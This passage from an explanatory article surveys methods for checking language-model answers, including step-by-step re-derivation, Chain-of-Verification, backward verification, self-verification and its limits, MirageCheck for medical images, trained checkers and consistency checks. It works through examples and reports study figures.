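A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24, while one unrelated result lowers it only to 0.85. Supported steps don't raise the score, because a long solution isn't more likely to be right just because more of its steps passed. Miao and colleagues chose the weights by hand, 1 for a contradiction and 0.3 for an unrelated result, so a score of 0.54 doesn't mean a 54% chance of being right.

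The scores can serve as weights in a vote. If two solutions to the jacket problem give £80 with scores of 0.54 and 0.24, and one gives £75 with a score of 1, then £75 wins by 1 to 0.78.

In one experiment, Miao and colleagues drew two solutions per question and used the scores to choose between them. An unweighted vote between two solutions is no better than a single answer, because any disagreement is a tie that must be broken at random. The last column, calculated from their figures, covers only questions where exactly one of the two solutions was right.

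| Test and model | Unweighted vote | With SelfCheck | Right solution chosen when only one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 61% |
| MathQA, GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 64.6% | 70% |
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 35.8% | 38.0% | 59% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 87.1% | 86.9% | 48% |
| MathQA, GPT-4 | 78.3% | 80.9% | 74% |
| MATH, GPT-4 | 47.9% | 51.3% | 67% |

These gains are now mainly of historical interest, but a smaller test on 100 MathQA questions shows where they came from. It measured how well GPT-3.5 could tell right solutions from wrong ones, where guessing scores 50%. Judging a whole solution scored 55.0%, and judging one step at a time, with everything before it visible, scored 57.2%. Showing the model only the information that the step depended on raised this to 63.1%. Hiding the step and having the model derive it again raised it to 66.7%. So most of the improvement came from narrowing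 what the model saw, and with so few questions, the last 3.6 points could be due to chance.

### A slip and a misreading in the same solution

Suppose 27 adults and 12 children visit a museum. An adult ticket costs £14 and a child ticket costs £6 less. The group has a £50 voucher. How much does it pay? The right answer is £424, but a model writes:

1. A child ticket costs £6.
2. The children's tickets cost 12 × £6 = £72.
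3. The adults' tickets cost 27 × £14 = £368.
4. All the tickets cost £72 + £368 = £440.
5. After the voucher, the group pays £440 − £50 = £390.

Step 3 contains an arithmetic slip, since 27 × 14 is 378. Step 1 uses £6 as the price of a child ticket, but the ticket is "£6 less", which makes it £8.

The slip is easy to catch. The goal is to find the cost of the adults' tickets, which requires only the number of adults and the price. The model will almost certainly get £378, which contradicts the original. Steps 2, 4 and 5 pass because the procedure takes the earlier results as given and checks only what follows from them.

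Step 1 may pass too. The model has to read the same sentence again, and whatever led it to misread "£6 less" is still there. The request for the goal can also pass the mistake on, because the model sees the original step when it answers and may describe the goal as "use the £6 child price". If the model gets 27 × 14 wrong in 2% of attempts but misreads the ticket price in 70%, a new derivation will expose the slip at least 98% of the time and the misreading at most 30% of the time. (In an experiment covered in the next section, solving again repeated the original error in 79% of cases.)

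A user who corrects only step 3 gets a new answer of £400. If the model misreads the price again when the user reruns the check, all five steps pass and the solution scores 1, although the answer is still £24 too low.

Catching a misreading requires a comparison with the question itself. In *RCoT*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT read a solution and write the question it seemed to answer. The model then split the rebuilt and original questions into separate conditions and compared them one by one. In the museum example, the child price would be £6 in the rebuilt question but £6 less in the original.

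Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by cause. The method was designed to find errors in which the model had overlooked or invented a condition or misunderstood the question, and it found 26 of those 45. It found none of the other 55, which included arithmetic slips, so it complements a new derivation of each step. Comparing the two questions condition by condition raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.0% to 82.0%, while comparing them as wholes lowered it to 74.2%.

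### Checking facts one at a time

Factual answers often have no chain of steps, but a user can still check their claims separately. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft, answers them and revises the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York but answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

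They tested several versions on Llama 65B, an early open model. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions with the draft in view. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate session that contained neither the draft nor the other questions. Another version also asked the model to compare each new answer with the draft. The table shows the results for short biographies, which an automatic fact-checker scored using retrieved documents.

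| Version | Facts the checker supported | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, with no checking | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with a separate comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and the separate comparison added another 7.7. New answers help only if the model detects that they conflict with the draft. The process worked mainly by deleting claims. Multiplying the two columns shows that the best version cut unsupported facts per biography from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8.

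The method deleted more from lists of people with a given profession and birthplace. In a version that answered all the questions together, without access to the draft, the share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%. But the average list shrank from 3.5 names to about one, and most of the remaining names were still wrong.

Dhuliawala and colleagues always had the model pick its most likely next token, which ruled out chance, so the new answers differed from the draft because the model was answering a different question. About 17% of the names in the draft lists were correct, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those people. A model can put someone on the wrong list even if it correctly answers a separate question about where that person was born.

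The wording of the questions also matters. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions such as "Where was she born?", compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

Asking the model about a step separately can't help when it has learned the wrong fact. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without external data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm incorrect responses.

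### Working backwards from the answer

A checker can also avoid repeating a calculation by assuming that its answer is right and working back to a number given in the question. In the museum problem, the checker can hide the number of adults and state that the group paid £424. Adding back the voucher gives £474, subtracting £96 for the children leaves £378, and dividing by £14 gives 27 adults, which matches the question. Starting from the wrong answer of £390 gives about 24.6 adults.

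Solving the problem in reverse may produce different errors because it uses different operations. A model that makes a mistake multiplying 27 by 14 may still divide 378 by 14 correctly. The result can also be checked against the 27, which comes from the question rather than the model.

However, the model can make the same misreading in both directions. If it again takes the child price to be £6, the wrong answer of £400 gives (£450 − £72) ÷ £14, which is exactly 27. Hiding the 6 instead may expose the error. The model then has to find how much less a child ticket costs, and £400 implies a child price of £6 and so a difference of £8, which contradicts the question. This works only if the model reads "less" correctly this time.

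Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model generate five candidate answers per question. For each candidate, they hid the numbers in the question in turn and had the model try ten times to recover them using that answer. They chose the candidate with the most matches. On GSM8K, this backward check raised an early OpenAI model's accuracy from 60.8% for a single answer to 65.1%. A majority vote alone reached 78.0% with the same model, and using the backward check to choose between the vote's top two answers raised that only to 78.3%.

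Some numbers in a question can't be recovered from its answer. Weng and colleagues give the example of a question about weekend pay that lists a worker's hours for Friday, Saturday and Sunday. Friday's hours don't affect the answer, so failing to recover them doesn't show whether the answer is right. The original method also has the model rewrite the question and answer as a statement, which can introduce mistakes. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) uses a fixed template instead. It also reports that combining the forward and backward results works better than using the backward ones alone.

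### Longer solutions and trained checkers

Later work has extended SelfCheck's search for what each step depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) links each step to the earlier steps it needs and checks it against only those steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to find these links. In the museum solution, the links would show that an error in step 1 affects steps 2, 4 and 5 but not step 3.

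Repeating single steps can make very long tasks feasible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made no errors. For each move, the model was given the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and the program sampled answers until one led every other by three votes.

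If the chance of a right sample is p and the model has only one likely wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k]

If one sample in a thousand is wrong, requiring a move to lead by three votes results in the wrong choice about once in a billion decisions. The chance of getting a million moves all right is then 99.9%, whereas with only one sample per move, at least one would almost certainly be wrong.

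This calculation assumes independent errors, but the real ones weren't fully independent. One move needed 18 rounds of votes. Errors were more common in replies that were very long or in the wrong format, so the program discarded those and generated new ones. The prompt also supplied a correct strategy, which left the model little to misread. The experiment is strong evidence that repeating steps removes slips, but it didn't test whether repeating them corrects a wrong plan.

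Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, trained reasoning models to decide when a step needs replacing. In their method, Self-Step Rejection, the model writes a passage of up to 2,048 tokens, and a small set of added weights scores it. If the score is too low, the program deletes the passage and the model writes another from the same starting point. The scorer is given the passage it judges, unlike the model in SelfCheck's third request. The replacement is still a new attempt, however, because the rejected passage is no longer in the context.

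To train the scorer, Xiong and colleagues had the model finish each partial solution 8 to 16 times and counted how often it reached the known right answer. They labelled as bad the first step after which this success rate was clearly more than 30% below its starting level. They ignored everything after that step, since later passages may go wrong only because of the earlier error. Training the scorer therefore required answer keys, which SelfCheck doesn't need.

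Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose by 5.4 to 10.1 points across three models. Rejecting passages at random didn't improve the average of Qwen3-14B, the model with the largest gain, so the choice of passages mattered. The gain also disappeared when the scorer judged passages of 512 tokens or fewer.

In one published example, Qwen3-14B misread an AIME problem about filling a grid, assuming a rule that the problem didn't contain. The scorer rejected that passage and a later unfinished one, and the model then reached the right answer, 81. A trained scorer can therefore reject some misreadings, but a selected example doesn't show how often this happens.

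### Cost compared with repeating the whole answer

SelfCheck needs four requests per step, or 20 for the five-step museum problem. A user could instead use those 20 requests to generate 20 complete answers, though complete answers are longer. The table compares several methods with a majority vote on the same model. The last column gives each method's token use as a share of the vote's.

| Method and model | Accuracy | Accuracy of a vote | Tokens, relative to the vote |
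|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the question, three attempts, ChatGPT (Xue and colleagues) | 84.5% | 83.5% | 97% |
| Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 79.8% | 103% |
| Self-Step Rejection, Qwen3-14B | 64.6% | 62.4% | 15% |
| Self-Step Rejection, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.5% | 30.2% | 17% |
| Self-Step Rejection, gpt-oss-20b | 66.8% | 70.6% | 17% |

The methods that checked every answer took about as much computation as voting and gained a point or less. Self-Step Rejection took much less because it replaced only about a fifth of the passages. It wasn't always more accurate, and for each model the best whole-solution method scored 0.5 to 3.8 points higher.

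The Chain-of-Verification figures come from *Derailer-Rerailer* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which also describes a system meant to save tokens by checking selectively. The system first draws a few whole answers and accepts them if they agree. If they differ, it builds a solution step by step, comparing two candidates for each step. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper reports 82.1% accuracy using a third of the tokens that voting used. That saving is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. About half of the questions went on to the step-by-step stage, which uses 1,458 tokens per question on its own, so this stage alone should average about 729 tokens across all questions, but the reported total is 592. The system also leaves self-consistent errors unchecked, because it accepts any answer that the samples agree on.

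Token counts leave out the time spent on training. Xiong and colleagues spent about 200 hours training the scorer for each model. On their 293 test problems, Qwen3-14B took 1.3 hours with Self-Step Rejection and 8.8 hours with a vote among eight solutions. If the training and test machines were equally expensive to run, Self-Step Rejection would have to process nearly 8,000 such problems before the time it saved made up for the training, so voting would be cheaper for a few hundred questions.

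## Asking the model to judge its own answer

The check that takes the least compute is to ask the model whether its answer is right, which researchers call self-verification. The usual argument for it is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one, so a model that often fails to solve a problem may still recognize a wrong solution.

Some problems are clearly easier to check than to solve. Finding a number x for which 2x³ − 3x² − 11x + 6 = 0 takes some work, but checking a proposed answer takes one line. With x = 3, the terms are 54 − 27 − 33 + 6, which add up to 0, so 3 is a solution. With x = 2, they add up to −12, so 2 is not. Substitution doesn't repeat the steps that led to the answer, so it can't repeat a mistake in them. But it only tests whether a given number is a solution. The equation has two other solutions, ½ and −2, and if the question asked for all of them, substituting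 3 won't show that the answer is incomplete.

A recalled fact can't be checked by substitution. If a model gives 1471 as the date of a battle and can't look the date up, its judgment of that answer has to come from the same training that produced it. ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was a real case was this kind of judgment.

A language model may struggle to check an answer even when a simple procedure would do it. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out that the argument that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes from the theory of computation, which compares how much work different procedures take. They suspect that models do something closer to approximate retrieval than to following a procedure. If so, how much work a proper check takes has little bearing on whether the model checks the answer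 correctly.

### Early hopes and the failure of self-correction

In the first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had models answer questions, then showed them each question with their answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones across trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, and larger models did better. The scores were well calibrated when the prompt included examples of such judgements, and less so without them.

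Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models tended to consider their own answers more plausible, which made those answers harder to judge. Accuracy and calibration also fell when the researchers replaced one option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above". A model can choose among listed answers by comparing them, but when it judges a single answer, it has nothing to compare that answer with. Verdicts improved when the model was first shown several of its other answers.

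A model that can partly identify its wrong answers may still be unable to correct them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. After two rounds, every model was less accurate on every test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of GSM8K word problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonsenseQA. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, and a request for a review may push the model towards one of them.

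Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported in earlier papers to how the experiments were set up. In some of them, the program used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to change an answer that was already right. GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA this way, but the test is multiple choice, so learning that an answer is wrong leaves fewer options to try. In another paper, the request for a review contained instructions that the original prompt had lacked. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% without a review and 75.1% with one.

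Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could improve their answers to general tasks when prompted to give themselves feedback. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. They concluded that the weak point was producing the feedback.

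Stechly and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 judges its own answers, using puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check exactly. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate request, and tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to stack blocks, and a disguised version changes the wording so that it no longer suggests blocks.

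| Puzzle | Solved with one answer | Solved when GPT-4 judged itself | Solved when the program judged | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% | 19% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% | 0.5% |

Checking a colouring only requires comparing the two ends of each link, but GPT-4 accepted just 4% of the correct colourings and 7% of the incorrect ones, so its approval was, if anything, slight evidence against a solution. It judged 72% of the colourings correctly, but would have scored 76% by rejecting them all. Judging its own answers did help in ordinary Blocksworld, where it rejected less than a fifth of the correct plans and accepted less than a fifth of the incorrect ones. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes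 correctly worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

A model may also fail to fix an answer after being told correctly that it is wrong. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models of the time to write trick questions that had a tempting wrong answer and did not copy known examples. They told each model which of its questions had failed, had it explain the failures and write itself advice, and then let it try again. In 97 of 120 cases, the model repeated the same kind of failure. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Replacing each failed question with a new one at the original success rate would have raised it to about 41%, so most of the gain could have come from having another try. Other models judged the questions and agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so these percentages are rough.

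### The same error in the model's own text

A model may know enough to spot an error and still not use that knowledge on its own text. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places. Sometimes the error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, was in the user's message, and the model replied to it. Otherwise it was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui then measured how often the model reached the right answer and defined

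blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's recovery rate is lower for its own errors than for the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of about 65%, and so does one that recovers from 40% and 14%. The average therefore doesn't show what share of their own errors the models missed.

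Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so most of these models could correct the error once something prompted them to. Tsui traces the problem to training examples. In five ordinary training sets, the typical example contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%.

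Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar experiment. They also planted errors in models' reasoning, and a range of open models corrected them, including some without training in long chains of thought. The two results are compatible because the blind spot is a ratio comparing how often a model corrects errors in its own text with how often it corrects them in the user's. A model with a blind spot can still correct many of the errors in its own text.

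Pasting an answer into a new message as if someone else had written it doesn't reliably remove the blind spot. When Tsui presented errors that the models had really made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They caught far more of the planted errors, which are often easier to catch because the model would never have made them itself. The 64.5% also doesn't carry over to a direct request for a verdict, because Tsui's models were partway through a reply that nobody had asked them to check.

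Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models are better critics of their own work, as they should be if practice with corrections is what matters. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models their earlier chain of thought and asked for a new confidence estimate. The stricter versions told the model to look for flaws first. In one example, a model had dated an artist's commission to 1961 with 75% confidence. It lowered this to 20% after noting that it had relied on guesses about the artist's life (the correct year was 1969). Looking for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking a model to find flaws may also lower its confidence in right answers. This can improve an overconfident model's calibration even if the model is no better at telling which answers are wrong.

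### Wrong answers about medical images

A model still favours its own mistakes when it isn't told who wrote the answer. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that accept images as well as text. Each model answered questions from five medical datasets, such as which organ or disease an image showed. In a fresh session, it then saw the image, question and proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

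The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, and 48.5% of their verdicts overall were wrong. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones. GPT-4 had made the opposite mistake on graph colouring, rejecting right answers, so a checker's bias has to be measured for each kind of task.

A checker that accepts almost every answer will accept most of its own errors, even if it has no preference for them. To test for such a preference, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A checker that accepts half of the comparable errors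 by other models would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% at 8.53.

The answers weren't labelled with a model's name, so the checkers can't have been favouring one. A simpler explanation is that a model gives a wrong answer because it rates that answer as likely, and it still rates it as likely when judging it. Pasting the answer into a fresh session removes the effect of the earlier conversation, but not this tendency.

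Jin and colleagues tested two other possible causes. One was that the checkers ignored the image. When they swapped in a similar image from the same dataset, the checkers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. The swap changed some verdicts, so the checkers were using the image to some extent. But it affected right and wrong answers about equally, so the image did little to help the checkers tell them apart.

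The other possible cause was bias from seeing the proposed answer. But when the checkers solved the question again without seeing that answer, they gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues ran some of their tests at temperature zero, which may explain part of the repetition if this was one of them. Still, the result is consistent with the model misreading the image in the same way each time.

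These false acceptances matter more when a system uses the verdicts to decide what to revise. Over five rounds of answering and judging, the models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9 and 96.0% ended up wrong and accepted. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

The 71.0% figure probably overstates the problem for other tasks. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on everyday images than on medical ones. The largest of the six models has about eight billion parameters.

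### Testing one visible difference

Jin and colleagues reasoned that the checker needed a narrower question whose answer was visible in the image. Their fix, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout and rechecks only answers the model has already accepted, such as a finding of pneumonia on a chest X-ray.

1. **Contrast.** In a fresh session, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says that the lung has collapsed. A further request turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the image, such as whether fine lung markings reach the edge of the chest.
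2. **Measure.** Another fresh session gets only the image and that question, and records what it sees. It sees neither diagnosis.
3. **Bind.** The model reads the recorded observation and both diagnoses in random order, and decides which one the observation supports. The program keeps the original acceptance only if the observation supports pneumonia.

The second diagnosis only helps to choose what to look for and doesn't count as a vote. The model makes the observation before it has the information to work out which diagnosis the observation would favour.

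Averaged over the 30 combinations, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from 72.9% in this comparison to 39.5%. The best rival method, in which the model describes the image before seeing the proposed answer, lowered it to 58.9%. MirageCheck's rate was thus 19.4 points lower, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as 14.6. Simply solving the problem again and comparing the answers did worse than an ordinary verdict, accepting about 90% of wrong answers.

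MirageCheck also rejects many more right answers. The paper reports that balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) rose from 55.5% to 61.2%. Together with the false acceptance rates, these figures imply that the models rejected about 16% of right answers before the repair and 38% after it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
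|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 84% | 73% | 1.15 |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% | 1.57 |

When 41% of answers are right to begin with, an answer the model accepts is right about 45% of the time after an ordinary verdict and 52% after MirageCheck. MirageCheck makes acceptance more informative, but still far too unreliable to base a diagnosis on. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, close to guessing. In the five-round test, it kept accuracy at 41.3% instead of letting it fall, but did not correct many errors.

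### Training a model to check

All of these checkers relied on whatever skill they already had at judging answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems. A program compared each solution with the correct answer, and the model earned a reward when its verdict matched the result. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution right would have been rewarded only half the time.

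Chen and colleagues compared this with the usual training, which rewards a model for solving problems. They tested how well each model judged another model's solutions, and how well it solved problems from six benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct verdicts: untrained | Correct verdicts: trained to solve | Correct verdicts: trained to judge | Problems solved: trained to solve | Problems solved: trained to judge |
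|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to judge improved the verdicts of all three models, and they then solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve them. The largest model needed only about a quarter as many tokens. The largest and smallest models solved the most problems (40.3% and 22.7%) when they alternated between the two kinds of training. Training to solve improved verdicts much less reliably, and it worsened those of the 3-billion-parameter model.

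Comparison with known answers made these verdicts informative. The trained checkers still gave the wrong verdict about a third of the time, and Chen and colleagues tested only small models on mathematics.

Proofs are harder to label, because a flawed argument can lead to a true conclusion. For DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a proof checker alongside the prover. The checker first learned from proofs that human experts had graded, and the prover then earned rewards for proofs that passed and for honestly reporting faults in its own work. Here the experts' grades did the job of the answer key. (Some other systems avoid such judgements by writing proofs that a computer can verify line by line.)

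Another approach is to make an ordinary checker harder to pass. A 2025 pipeline for International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a model revise its proofs in response to a checker's criticism, and accepted a proof only after it passed the check repeatedly.

Repeated checks matter when a system revises until the checker approves, because each wrong draft is another chance for a mistaken approval. Suppose a checker approves 90% of right proofs and 30% of wrong ones. If the prover can't solve the problem and submits ten wrong drafts, there is a 97% chance that the checker will approve at least one. If each draft must pass five independent checks, the chance that a wrong draft passes is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 2%. A right proof passes all five checks only 59% of the time, but the prover can submit another.

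Repeating the check helps only if the checker misses different wrong proofs on different passes. If it misses the same 30% every time, five passes approve as many wrong proofs as one pass.

### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

Models often recognize facts that they couldn't recall, as people do with names, so self-verification may help even with factual questions, which seem to be its worst case. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts and found that they learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to other material, the models lost the ability to state a fact before they lost the ability to recognize it.

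To see whether this holds for larger models, Davidson and colleagues asked several GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about events from 2002 to 2024. Each model had to state a fact, accept the correct version of it and reject a slightly altered one. The advantage of checking depended on how much people had written about the subject:

- **Closing values of the S&P 500 share index**, which the press covers heavily, were easy both to recall and to check. The leading models were right more than 90% of the time, so checking had little to add.
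- **Scores of NBA basketball games** were often easier to check than to recall, especially for older games.
- **Winning lottery numbers** attract little lasting coverage. For early draws, the models could neither recall nor check them reliably, and even for recent ones, recall never caught up with checking.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. It was therefore 6.7 times as likely to accept a right score as a wrong one, so if a score had an even chance of being right, the model's acceptance raised that chance to 87%. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change overall checking accuracy, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

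However, the scores were altered at random by up to ten points, whereas a user who asks a model to check its own answer shows it a score that the model already found likely. The model would probably accept an error of that kind more often, as the medical models did, so the 87% is best read as applying to scores from another source. Self-checking is also risky for facts that change over time. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but often accepted either one as correct.

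A user can test how informative a model's yes is by asking about an altered version of the answer in a separate session. Davidson and colleagues give the example of two people who disagree about a score from 2013. They estimate that GPT 5.4 would accept only the right score 70% of the time, both scores 10%, neither 18% and only the wrong one about 2%. These estimates assume the two verdicts are independent. If the model accepts both scores, the user can't tell from its answers which is right.

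## Changing the wording, the method or the model between repeats

A repeat can catch an error only if it changes whatever caused the error. A user can vary the temperature, the wording or language of the question, the solution method, and the model, listed here from the smallest change to the largest. Researchers usually compare these changes by how much they lower the correlation between errors.

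### Temperature, wording and language

Samples drawn at a moderate temperature still share many of their errors. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each school word problem in a set, at a temperature of 0.7. The correlation between errors was 0.59, so the 32 answers gave as much information about the model's accuracy as 1.67 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested a panel of nine different models and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 hardly changed the panel's effective number of votes (2.18 to 2.17).

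Changing the prompt does slightly more. Yu and colleagues compared eight samples from one prompt with one sample from each of eight differently structured prompts, using five models and 12 benchmarks. The varied prompts lowered the correlation between samples in 55 of the 60 combinations, by 16% on average. But this added only 0.29 to the effective number of samples, and the accuracy of a vote changed little in either direction.

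A lower correlation between errors doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. A prompt so bad that the model answered at random would produce errors unrelated to any others, but it would only add noise to the vote. Varied prompts can also introduce a shared error. When a very small model answered questions with two options, varying the prompts nearly doubled the correlation between its errors, because the prompts pushed it towards option B, which it chose 77% of the time.

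*Nine Judges* found no benefit from rewording. The panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.17 independent votes with a new wording and 2.15 with the answer labels in reverse order. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the number to 1.94, so written reasoning made the models' mistakes more alike.

Translating the question is a bigger change than rewording it. It could help if the model had learned a false claim mainly from text in one language, but it can also change the question's meaning. Neither study tried translation.

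### A different method

A new method can avoid a mistake that comes from the old one. In the jacket problem, the model wrongly added back the £20 that the shop had taken off. If the user asks it to multiply by 0.75 for the cut and by 1.25 for the rise, there is no £20 to add back, and 80 × 0.75 × 1.25 gives the right price of £75. But if the model misreads the rise as 25% of the original price, it can make that mistake with any method.

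Some of Yu and colleagues' prompts changed the method, for example from algebra to estimation. On mathematics, the varied prompts typically lowered the correlation by 22%, but the experiment can't show how much of that drop came from changing the method rather than the wording. A user who asks for a new method should check the working to see whether the model used it.

### Questions whose answers must fit together

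Another option is to ask a different question whose answer has to be consistent with the original answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to find mistakes where nobody knows the right answer. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although this doesn't show which.

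The simplest check of this kind uses two probabilities that must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will become law this year and, in a separate session, a 55% chance that it won't. These add up to 115%. Someone betting at these odds could charge 60p for a promise to pay £1 if the bill becomes law this year, and 55p for a promise to pay £1 if it doesn't. They would collect £1.15 and pay out £1, making 15p either way.

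*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by a guaranteed profit like this one, but in a market where prices move as the bettor trades. If the model gives an event the probability a and its opposite the probability b, the profit works out as

−2 × ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

This score is 0 whenever a and b add up to one, and 0.023 for the bill. The forecaster fails the check if the score is 0.01 or more. The same deviation from 100% gives a higher score when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. For example, 55% and 50% add up to 105% and pass with a score of 0.0025, while 97% and 8% also add up to 105% but fail with a score of 0.013.

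Even very strong systems fail such checks. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 positions that they rotated or mirrored in ways that can't affect the result. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), its evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the experimenters added crimes to the suspect's record.

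Two answers from a language model can also conflict by chance, because each is a single sample. Averaging several sampled answers to each question before comparing the results makes this less likely.

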